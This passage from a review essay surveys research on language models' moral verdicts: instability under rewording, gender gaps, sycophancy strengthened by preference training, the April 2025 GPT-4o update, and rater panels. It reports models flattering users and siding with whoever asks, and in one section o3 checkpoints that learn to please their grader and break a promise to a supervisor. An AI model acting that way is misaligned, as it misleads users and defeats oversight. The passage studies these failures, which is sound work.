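where σ is the logistic function, θ is the model's position on the dilemma according to separate ratings, m is the strength of the pull and s is how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. On an evenly balanced case (θ = 0), the two wordings give 73% and 27%. On a clear one (θ = 0.8), they give 99% and 95%. A developer who tested only clear cases could easily decide that the model had no bias, though people are most likely to ask for advice about the close ones.

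Letting the model reply in its own words removed most of the problem. Huang had models state a decision in free text, which models from two families then classified. The classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies both scored, and the classified decisions matched the separate ratings well (median correlation 0.87). That is encouraging for ordinary chat, where few people demand a one-word answer. But the dilemmas were well-known ones, such as whether to sacrifice one person for others, and each estimate used at most 18 of them.

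### Retelling the same quarrel

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts about everyday quarrels from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and strangers judge who was in the wrong. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote each post in 11 ways. Two reviewers read 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that every one kept the original conflict.

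Four chat models then blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or gave no verdict. The researchers also varied the instructions, using a smaller set of posts. The table shows how often a change altered the verdict:

| What changed | GPT-4.1 | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Small edits, such as a different location | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| Persuasive cues | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Point of view | 17.2% | 24.3% |
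| Explanation requested before the verdict | 21.0% | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system message | 39.0% | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 47.0% | 55.0% |

(The system message is the part of a prompt where a developer, rather than the user, normally gives instructions.)

To measure chance variation, the researchers ran every unchanged post three times. The three verdicts differed in 3.9% of cases for GPT-4.1 and 8.3% on average. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that small edits had no more effect than chance, but this probably understates the edits' effect. If the splits were usually two to one, a fresh run of an unchanged post would differ from the majority in only about 3% to 6% of cases. The average for edited posts was 7.5%, so moving a quarrel from one town to another does seem to change the verdict occasionally.

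The effect of point of view is much larger, and by the f/2 rule it implies that at least 12% of those verdicts were mistaken. Retelling the story in the third person changed 27.3% of verdicts. Keeping the first person but removing the forum's slang and ending with "Am I at fault?" still changed 21.3%. Much of the effect must therefore come from dropping the forum's language and its way of putting the question, rather than from changing the narrator. Perhaps being "at fault" is also a slightly different charge from being an "asshole", in which case some of the changes are legitimate.

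Persuasive cues are harder to assess because some contain evidence. For example, if the narrator admits to having reacted this way before, a fair judge might well take that into account. Adding that most people blamed the narrator raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points, and adding a line of self-defence raised it by 1.9 points.

In one post, the narrator had questioned a girlfriend's decision to drink tea, because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody, but all three blamed the narrator when "I don't think I did anything wrong here" replaced the closing question. The new sentence added no information about what had happened, so two people who had behaved identically could receive different verdicts because one sounded more confident.

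Close cases were again the least stable. Verdicts that blamed everyone changed 50.6% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. Across all the rewritten posts, 58% of the changes reversed whether the narrator was to blame at all. The figure for GPT-4.1 was 28%, so most of its changes only redistributed the blame.

With no instructions, the models gave no verdict on 21% of the posts, and the share on which they blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Some of this may be due to a tendency to side with the user. Some of it is probably measurement error, because a model had to sort each piece of advice into a category, and two people who did the same task agreed on the category only 66.1% of the time. They agreed 88.7% of the time on whether the reply blamed the narrator.

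This complicates Huang's encouraging result for free text. Huang's prompt told models to state a decision, whereas here they received only a story. The same model can give a clear verdict or avoid one depending on instructions that a user never sees. Models built to reason at length weren't much more consistent. Four of them changed 19.4% of their verdicts across different forms of instruction, and OpenAI's o3-mini changed 17.2%.

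### Men and women in the same story

Fulgu and Capraro (2024) found early evidence of unequal treatment by gender in GPT-4. In *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, they asked it whether various acts would be acceptable to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). It rated harassing a woman 1 in all 50 attempts, while its ratings averaged 3.34 for harassing a man and 3.61 for sacrificing a person's life. In a longer story about disarming a bomb, its ratings averaged 6.40 for violence by a woman against a man and 1.75 for violence by a man against a woman.

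The questions are far-fetched, and GPT-4 is long out of date. *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models with GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 scenarios in which the narrator has clearly behaved badly. Each scenario has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". In one scenario, the narrator secretly listens to a partner's practice recordings for a bird-mimicry competition, then asks whether this was reasonable. Gemini 3 Pro scored the replies for blame, sympathy and tone.

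The results for GPT-5.4 were as follows:

| Measure | Couples: man | Couples: woman | Public: man | Public: woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies putting all the blame on the narrator | 90.2% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Share of reply spent correcting or accusing | 69.3% | 60.8% | 60.8% | 56.2% |
| Share of reply showing sympathy | 9.6% | 15.5% | 10.2% | 11.9% |
| Severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.07 | 2.66 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

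All ten models blamed men more often than women. On average, they assigned full blame to men 23 percentage points more often in quarrels between couples and 6 points more often in public disputes, such as those at work.

The paper's title attributes the gap to the man being the wrongdoer, but the couples' stories switch the partner's gender along with the narrator's. The models may therefore be harsher on male narrators because the victim is a woman, because the offender is a man, or both. The public stories change only the narrator's gender and leave the other person's unstated, so their smaller gap is the cleaner estimate of harshness towards men, although public quarrels also give a model less material for sympathetic explanations. Versions with same-sex couples would help separate the two effects.

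Physical danger can't be the main reason for the unequal verdicts, because the gap in full blame was 19 points for minor violence, 21 for control over money and 26 for invasion of privacy. The argument that a man's aggression is usually more dangerous to a woman than the reverse could justify a difference only in stories about violence.

Gemini 3 Pro graded the replies and was also one of the ten models tested, so grader bias is a more serious concern. When GPT-5.4 graded the replies instead, the gap went in the same direction in 97.5% of the comparisons. Three people who compared 200 pairs of replies without being told the narrator's gender also mostly agreed with the scores.

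Effects are smaller and more varied when the case has two sides. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, Liu, Yu and Liu (2026) gave seven models Chinese-language dilemmas in which two people propose different decisions, then swapped the people's genders. The decision changed in 8.1% of cases on average and in 7.4% for GPT-4o-mini. In 85% of GPT-4o-mini's changes, the model backed whichever proposal came from the woman. Because few of its decisions changed, it chose the woman's proposal only 52.6% of the time overall.

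According to the models' own reports, gender often had no influence on decisions that had just changed when the gender was changed. Fulgu and Capraro found something similar with GPT-4. When it ranked the same acts directly, its rankings did not differ between male and female victims. Asking a model whether it treats men and women equally is therefore a poor test of whether it does.

In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) took 550 single-sentence claims about what someone deserves, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", and wrote each in 27 versions, for a total of 14,850 sentences. Nine models from six families judged each sentence fair or unfair. All nine judged sentences about men fair less often than sentences about women, by between 2.4 and 14 percentage points. Most of the models judged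 sentences about non-binary people fair more often than sentences about either men or women. For GPT-4o mini, the difference was 9.8 points compared with men and 5.2 points compared with women.

The wording may explain part of this. In many versions, the researchers added "as a man" or "as a woman" after the pronoun. "I, as a man, deserve a raise" can suggest that being a man is one reason for the raise, and a reader might fairly object to that. The same wording used for a disadvantaged group may sound like a complaint about past treatment. If so, the added words change the claim, and different verdicts are not necessarily inconsistent.

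### Whether feedback training caused the gender gap

Fulgu and Capraro suspected that fine-tuning was the cause, but their evidence is indirect. GPT-4 strongly distinguished between male and female victims of harassment and abuse, which are central to debates about gender equality, but not between male and female victims of torture. A general protectiveness towards women, learned from ordinary text, should have affected its judgements of all three. They also cite earlier experiments in which the gender of the person acting made no difference to people's judgements. When GPT-3.5 assigned a female author to a child's description of drawing himself as a boy, it sometimes cited "diversity" as the reason.

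These results do not show what happened in training. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, and the researchers did not test a base model. GPT-4 may have learned to automatically reject phrases such as "abuse a woman", and it could have learned this from demonstrations, rankings or written safety rules.

Si and colleagues come closer by comparing a base version of the small model Qwen3-4B with versions trained to follow instructions. In quarrels between couples, the base version put full blame on 19.3% of men and 11.8% of women. The instruction-trained version did so for 48.9% of men and 23.3% of women, so the gap grew from 7.5 points to 25.6. Part of this growth came from the model blaming both men and women more often, but the ratio of the men's rate to the women's also rose, from 1.6 to 2.1.

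The pattern isn't clear in the public quarrels, where the gap was 9.9 points in the base version, 12.9 in the instruction-trained version and 6.7 in a version trained to reason. The base model already blamed men more often, so post-training can't have created the whole difference, but it seems to have enlarged it, at least for couples. The comparison covers only one family of models and doesn't separate the effects of demonstrations from those of preference training.

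Fernandes and colleagues conjecture that texts about non-binary people often discuss equality and that models absorb the association, but they did not investigate the cause. Demir and colleagues' work on reward models shows that preference training can spread differences in how a chatbot treats men and women. However, human feedback is still only a possible cause of the harsher verdicts on men. Researchers could test this directly by training copies of one base model with and without preference data, then giving every copy the same paired stories.

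### The same verdict for different reasons

Developers more often check a model's social judgements by comparing them with people's. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) examined what this comparison can miss. They chose 500 short moral questions from ETHICS, a public dataset. Three people from a pool of five answered each question and gave reasons, as did seven models.

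ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority on 88.3% of the questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 88.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.9%. People agreed with one another 88.1% of the time, so judged on verdicts alone, these models are about as good as another person.

People and models gave consistently different reasons. In one question, someone who should pay at a toll booth refuses "because I stole this car". All the people and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three people called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model called it morally wrong. For questions of this kind, people most often chose "irrelevant", at 37.9%, while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. When people named a moral principle in these cases, they most often named keeping promises, which the models mentioned far less.

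Suppose the user had promised to give a reading at their sister's wedding, then stayed away. A person and a model may both judge this wrong, the person because of the broken promise and the model because the sister's feelings were hurt. If the sister turns out not to mind, only the person's reason still applies, so the two would give different verdicts on a case that no benchmark had included.

But people's reasons also differed from one another's. The researchers measured the overlap between two judges by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number either chose. On the questions about duties and excuses, the average overlap was 0.265 between two people and 0.235 between a person and a model. On everyday right and wrong, the figures were 0.420 and 0.350. A model's reasons therefore overlapped with a person's only slightly less than another person's did. The stronger evidence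 that models differ from people is that all the models differed in the same way, choosing general moral disapproval more often and promises less often.

The leading models were also more alike than people were. They agreed on 91.2% of verdicts, and the reasons they gave about everyday right and wrong had an overlap of 0.687. When three chatbots agree about a quarrel, the person consulting them may not realize that this is closer to one opinion repeated than to three independent ones.

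When Huang required a decision, the models also committed to one side in 97.5% of their free-text replies, even though the cases were dilemmas. Huang didn't give people the same task, so this result doesn't show how much more decisive models are than people. It does mean that a firm answer is weak evidence about whether the question was close.

### Forum votes and majorities as a standard

The votes on r/AmItheAsshole are an attractive standard for grading judgements about people's conduct because they cover thousands of real quarrels, posted by people who chose to be judged there. They are the correct standard if a developer wants to predict how the forum's users would vote.

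The forum's votes are a weak standard for what a fair person would say. Voters choose which posts to read, and they hear only the narrator's side. The usual verdict is that the other person was at fault, so a model that always blamed the other person would often agree with the forum without judging anything. Old posts may also be in a model's training text, so high agreement could come partly from memory. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used posts from early 2025 to reduce that risk, and their main test compared each model with itself, so it didn't depend on the votes.

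A representative survey, such as the American sample in the first study by Cheung and colleagues, improves on the forum by controlling who answers, but it still covers only one country. A small expert panel is similarly limited and includes fewer people. Machidon and colleagues note that their annotators shared a broadly Central European background, and they treat the majority view as a point of comparison, not as moral truth.

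Majority verdicts can also be biased. Most people have some omission bias, so a model trained to match them exactly would have as much of it as they do and still get a perfect score. Tests with paired cases can catch this bias, but they can't show whether a perfectly consistent model is too strict with everyone. An evaluation that combined paired cases with majority verdicts would cover more. It could also record how divided people were, which may be the most useful thing for the person who missed the wedding to know. A single label doesn't show whether 95% or 51% of people shared the verdict.

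## Agreement with the user and its effect on people who ask for a verdict

Someone who asks a chatbot about a quarrel is usually one of the people in it. If the chatbot tends to side with whoever is typing, a user and their sister who fell out over a missed wedding can each describe it and be told that they behaved well. One likely cause of this sycophancy is training chatbots to give answers that people like.

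### How liking becomes agreement

A labeller may prefer a supportive answer because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's opinion. Either way, a reward model trained on such rankings learns that agreement raises the score. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what reinforcement learning then does. For the best model under the usual objective, and for any one prompt,

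change in the rate of agreement = Cov( A, e^(r/β) ) / mean of e^(r/β)

Here, A is 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, r is the answer's score, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. The covariance and the mean are over the starting model's answers. Agreement therefore rises if e^(r/β) is higher on average for answers that agree with the user than for answers that don't.

This can happen even when agreeing answers have the lower average score. Suppose the starting model agrees with the user half the time. Every critical answer scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the rest are charming enough to score 2. Training at β = 1 lowers the rate of agreement from 50% to 38%, but training at β = 0.2 raises it to 94% because the charming answers dominate.

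The change is also multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the starting model's rate of agreement. This factor is 0.25 when the model agrees half the time and about 0.01 when it agrees 1% of the time. Training therefore has little agreement to amplify when the model almost never accepts a user's factual error, but it can raise agreement much more when a user asks for a verdict on a close family quarrel.

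Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a chat model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had averaged higher, and less often on the rest.

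So on most prompts these reward models scored truthful answers higher. Labellers who know the facts can mark down a false answer even if it is pleasant, but no fact about the wedding gives them the same reason to mark down "you did nothing wrong".

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. They did not test this. A labeller who reads a stranger's account of the wedding has no stake in the verdict, but a user who clicks "thumbs up" is rating a judgement of their own conduct, without any rating from the sister to balance it.

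Rankings are probably not the only source, since Yang and colleagues found most of the sycophancy already in place after supervised fine-tuning.

As a remedy, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief, just large enough to stop training from increasing agreement. This returns a model to its starting level of sycophancy but does not eliminate it. The method also needs a program that can recognise agreement, which is hard when the agreement is only implied. For example, "It sounds as though you had a lot going on that weekend" could express sympathy or excuse what the user did.

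### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about a day.

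OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared within days and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training in more detail. OpenAI combines several weighted reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, including ones to memory and to the freshness of the data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

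A made-up example shows how a small change in weights could do this. Suppose the main signal scores the reproachful answer about the wedding one point above the reassuring one, while the thumbs signal scores the reassuring answer two points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the reproachful answer leads by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the reassuring answer leads by 0.2. If the two answers were initially equally likely and β is 0.1, the chance of reassurance rises from about 2% to 88%, even though each signal's scores are unchanged.

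OpenAI did not publish the real weights, or a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs data. It called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The two accounts also leave unclear how new the practice was. The first describes thumbs data as an ordinary part of how OpenAI teaches its models, and the second as an additional reward signal that came with this update. In a comment in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, took this to be the first use of such a reward and thought including the data at all was risky.

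OpenAI's testing missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it required before a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but the test relied partly on the same thumbs clicks that the training had just begun to reward. A model that had learned to win approval would be expected to do well. Some of the company's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI favoured the test results over these impressions, which it later called the wrong decision.

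Afterwards, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to blocking launches over problems of behaviour or personality, even based on testers' impressions, and planned an optional trial phase in which users could give early feedback. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction and let people choose among several default personalities. That choice may not help with quarrels, because a user who has just fallen out with a sister can choose an agreeable personality.

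OpenAI admitted that it had not paid much attention to people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that had been less common a year earlier.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

A developer can give users' clicks less weight and rely on a stricter grader, such as a language model with written rules. Reinforcement learning may then teach the chat model to aim for high scores from that grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved during a training run that included no safety training.

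A model that does what its developers want will usually behave like one that does what its grader rewards, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents with opposite messages. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

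| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted completion | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also sided more with the grader over users or developers across 14 programming tests that concerned only style, such as which quotation marks to use. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others.

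These experiments did not involve family quarrels, and finished models also go through safety training. If the reward comes from users' approval, a model that follows its grader will flatter users who ask it to judge a social matter. If the grader penalises flattery, the model may become franker, or it may learn to flatter in language that the grader doesn't recognise.

### How often models side with the user

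The best-known measurements come from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), which tested 11 models on three collections of text. One collection consisted of 2,000 r/AmITheAsshole posts on which the forum's verdict went against the poster. The models had to reply with only a verdict, and on average they cleared the poster in 51% of cases.

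One post came from someone who had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. According to The Decoder, the top-voted human reply explained that having no bins means visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o replied that the poster was not at fault, praised the intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

The paper compares the 51% with a human rate of 0%, but the human rate is zero because the researchers chose only posts where people had blamed the poster. Another group of people would surely have cleared some of those posters. The result still held up when the researchers used the judgements of paid online workers instead of the forum's.

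A second collection, of 3,027 general requests for advice, has a more natural baseline. Human replies endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models' rate was on average 48 higher, apparently in percentage points. This rate counts only replies that took an explicit position, which excludes more than two thirds of a typical model's answers. The third collection described harmful acts such as deceit and forgery, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

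The preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives more detail on the models, which included GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The GPT-4o version dated from November 2024, so the update that OpenAI withdrew can't explain its results.

Shaoshuai Meng, a biologist at Peking University, responded in a letter to *Science*. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* accepted the main findings but raised questions about method and interpretation. The researchers' reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, concedes that no single group of people is a perfect baseline, because users treat a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider at different times. Strangers with no stake in the quarrel are a suitable baseline for the neutral outsider. The reply does not settle whether the judgements of the asker's friends would have been closer to the models' or further away.

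### The latest measurements of ChatGPT

A model that sides with a poster whom a forum has blamed could just be lenient. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a benchmark that some of the same researchers built, has a better test that gives the model both sides of the same quarrel. It pairs a post whose writer the forum cleared with a version told from the other person's point of view. A model that clears both narrators is siding with whoever is speaking.

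Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, gave 1,000 such pairs to four models in May 2026. They used each model in two ways: through the ordinary app or website, and through the application programming interface (API), which developers use to connect their own software to a model. The table shows how often each model cleared both sides:

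| Model | API | App |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

If at least one of the two people was at fault in each of these pairs, at least 22% of the ChatGPT app's verdicts were mistaken. Both people may have behaved acceptably in some of the quarrels, and the test allowed only "at fault" or "not at fault". But that doesn't explain why the same model cleared both sides more than twice as often in the app.

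The experiment can't show what caused the difference. An app adds hidden instructions, often to be warm, and may route questions differently. Each question began a new conversation, so earlier messages in the thread could not have affected the answer. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy relied mainly on the API. Such studies may make ChatGPT look more impartial than it is for ordinary users, although DeepSeek's results showed the opposite difference.

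Klem and Peters also had the models reply freely to 1,000 posts by people the forum had blamed. GPT-4o scored whether each reply validated the user, softened the criticism or accepted the user's account of the problem. Between 92% and 96% of GPT-5.3's replies in the app did each of these. These figures deserve less trust because, in a check of 100 replies from all the models, GPT-4o scored 53% as accepting the user's account, while two people scored 31% and 36% that way.

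*FIGS* (2026), a newer benchmark, objects that these three measures treat warmth as sycophancy. Deliberately cold replies written for the study did well on all three, but most of these replies failed a separate test of whether they gave the user as much validation as the case deserved. An answer can acknowledge that missing the wedding was painful and still say that it was wrong. The objection doesn't apply to the paired verdicts.

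Open flattery seems to have declined, though a model can still take its users' side without praising them. Klem and Peters report an earlier audit by Kirgis and colleagues, who held 20-turn conversations with OpenAI's models and rated the intensity of any praise. In the ChatGPT app, the average rating fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with GPT-5.

GPT-5.3 was ChatGPT's default model until 5 May 2026, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5.5. The figures are therefore recent, but they don't cover the later GPT-6 models.

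### What agreement does to the person asking

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments on 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum, where voters had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their conduct. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

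Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour, on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the approving group's average minus the disapproving group's, with the percentage difference in brackets:

| Experiment | People | How right they felt | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
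| Imagined quarrel, reply from "a person" or "an AI" | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

Participants in the imagined quarrels also wrote a message to the other person. After disapproval, 75% of the messages apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after approval. A friendly tone made no significant difference to these judgements.

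People rated the approving chatbot's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In the live chats, participants trusted its competence 8% more and its morals 9% more. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would reward the kind of reply that made people less willing to apologise.

The main weakness of the experiments is that every participant met a chatbot that either approved or disapproved, so the results can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of being told off. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that people often took supposedly neutral replies as mild approval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the wrong. Some people may have had nothing to apologise for, and the disapproving chatbot would have given them bad advice.

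The experiments also used an instruction to produce the agreement, so they don't test the effect of human feedback. Meng writes in a letter that the experiments link alignment strategies to people's behaviour, but their design doesn't support that claim.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added the missing neutral chatbot, which presented several perspectives without taking a side. In an experiment with 1,099 people and a single conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than users of the neutral one. Blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, so this result doesn't contradict the earlier study, but it does suggest that part of the earlier gap came from the disapproving chatbot.

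In a longer, three-week study, 1,364 people either discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. The sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, though they spent no less time with other people. The difference is small, but friends and relatives can't always agree, and they may seem less understanding than a chatbot that does.

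In another of the group's studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels. The sycophantic one was the first choice of 54.6%, mostly because it seemed to understand them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

Warning people about sycophancy seems to do little to reduce its influence. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss their own conflicts with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot, but did not significantly change how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. The study was too small to confirm or rule out a small benefit.

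### Why good advice can also be biased

People often rate moral advice from chatbots highly. In 2023, Christian Terwiesch and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School compared ChatGPT's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026) reports that participants who didn't know the source preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time, and that experienced professionals couldn't tell which was more useful. In a further study, people reluctant to take ethical advice from a chatbot became more willing after seeing its quality. The latest paper from this work appeared in *Scientific Reports*, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

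*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* had a similar result. Americans rated GPT-4o's ethical advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. That study builds on the "moral Turing test", in which people compare moral judgements from humans and machines and try to tell them apart. In a version that Garcia, Qian and Palminteri ran in 2024, 230 people generally preferred the models' judgements, but agreed less with judgements they believed a machine had written. The participants were guessing the source, so they may have attributed judgements to a machine because they disagreed with them.

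AI advice can also influence people who trust it less than human advice. Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that a person had written it. Participants trusted the reply less when it was labelled as AI, but it influenced their judgement just as much. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) covered 6,896 people in 12 countries, who trusted human advisers more but still tended to move their judgements towards the AI's advice. *Justification optional*, which reported an experiment on 1,269 people, found that they accepted ChatGPT's moral advice as readily without reasons as with them. The same was true when they thought the adviser was human.

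Participants in the Wharton study were judging advice on other people's problems, so flattery can't easily explain why they liked it. Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had found through training. Both are strengths in an advice column, because most readers from that culture will find an average answer sensible, and a clear, considerate explanation is better than a muddled one.

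A reader can tell from a single reply whether it is clear, kind and well argued, but would need to see the reply to the other person to tell that the model favours whoever is asking. Suppose a user stays away from a wedding to protect their health, and their sister tells them she is hurt. The user might read that staying away was reasonable, while the sister might read that anyone would be hurt by an empty seat and that she was right to say so. Each reply could be well written and contain nothing false. Raters reward both good writing and agreement with the user, so training on their approval can improve the writing while increasing the bias.

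The bias is also hard to notice. Stanford University (2026), describing the work of Cheng and colleagues, gives the example of a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model's reply called the behaviour "unconventional" and attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship apart from money, without stating that the user was right. Participants rated sycophantic and critical chatbots as equally objective. In the experiment on perceived sources, agreement had a stronger effect on participants who thought their adviser was objective.

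A user can run a rough version of the paired test by opening a new conversation and telling the story as the sister would. If ChatGPT clears her too, its first verdict was weak evidence about who was in the wrong.

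## Wider panels of raters and written rules

Training on users' approval teaches a model to take the user's side, and when about 40 contractors rank the answers, the model learns their preferences. Researchers have tried to include a wider range of judgements by recruiting many more raters from many more places. Companies have also begun to write rules for how a model should behave, so that less depends on individual people's preferences.

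### The people behind PRISM

Several of the tests of reward models used ratings from PRISM, a collection designed to bring more people into the training data. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, who first answered a survey about their background, their experience with language models and how they wanted models to behave. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. The researchers sought prompts about values and cross-cultural controversies, where people often disagree.

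A panel this large is much less likely to leave a group out. If 2% of a population belongs to a religious minority, a random group of 40 people has a 45% chance of including none of them, while one of 1,500 would include about 30. But only PRISM's British and American samples matched the census, so the data shows differences among Britons more reliably than differences between Britons and Nigerians.

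OpenAI gave InstructGPT's raters guidelines on what makes an answer good, but PRISM gave its raters none. This removes one way for a developer's opinions to affect the ratings, but it also leaves each rater to choose a standard. One may favour sympathetic answers and another clear verdicts, even if they hold the same views on weddings.

A code links each rating to the rater's profile, so others can check who disagreed with whom. Li and colleagues compared reward models with these raters and found that agreement varied more between religious groups than between locations. This result measures how well the models matched people, not how much people differed from each other, but it suggests that a panel balanced by country could miss much of the disagreement within each country.

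A different panel should also produce a different model. The best evidence is the experiment in which Liu and colleagues mixed Democratic and Republican survey answers in different proportions. The effect could be much smaller with ratings of ordinary chatbot replies, because the replies being compared may hardly differ in the values they express.

### Too little choice between answers

Raters can express a disagreement only when the answers they compare differ on it. Suppose a chat model treats attendance at a family wedding as a duty in 2% of its replies and as a personal choice in the rest. If a rater ranks four replies, the chance that the set includes both views is 1 − 0.98⁴ − 0.02⁴, or about 8%. In the other 92% of rankings, raters who disagree about family duty can only choose based on tone, length and the kind of practical advice given. Recruiting raters in Dhaka doesn't raise the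 8%, because that figure depends on the model that wrote the replies and not on who ranks them.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. A model could not learn some of these preferences from comparisons collected in the usual way, because the candidate answers were too similar. Similarly, Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training changed most opinions very little until they built pairs of answers that took opposite sides.

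The researchers propose having the model write a set of deliberately different answers. They collected their Community Alignment dataset this way, with almost 200,000 comparisons from people in the five countries. In the wedding example, a set that always included one "duty" answer and one "choice" answer would raise the 8% to 100%.

Somebody still has to decide how the answers should differ. A set of answers ranging from traditional to secular views of family might leave out the one many people would have liked best, such as asking the sister what the absence meant to her. The researchers also don't want models to adopt every preference they can learn. They see the ability to represent different preferences as an intermediate step, after which a developer must decide which ones to act on.

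### Ratings without a settled preference

More raters and more varied answers help only if people have preferences to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often don't, drawing on about sixty years of research on surveys. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question at different times, many of their answers hardly correlated. These people seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway.

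Some participants in PRISM rated exactly the same reply more than once, which gave the researchers examples of three ways a rating can fail to reflect a stable preference:

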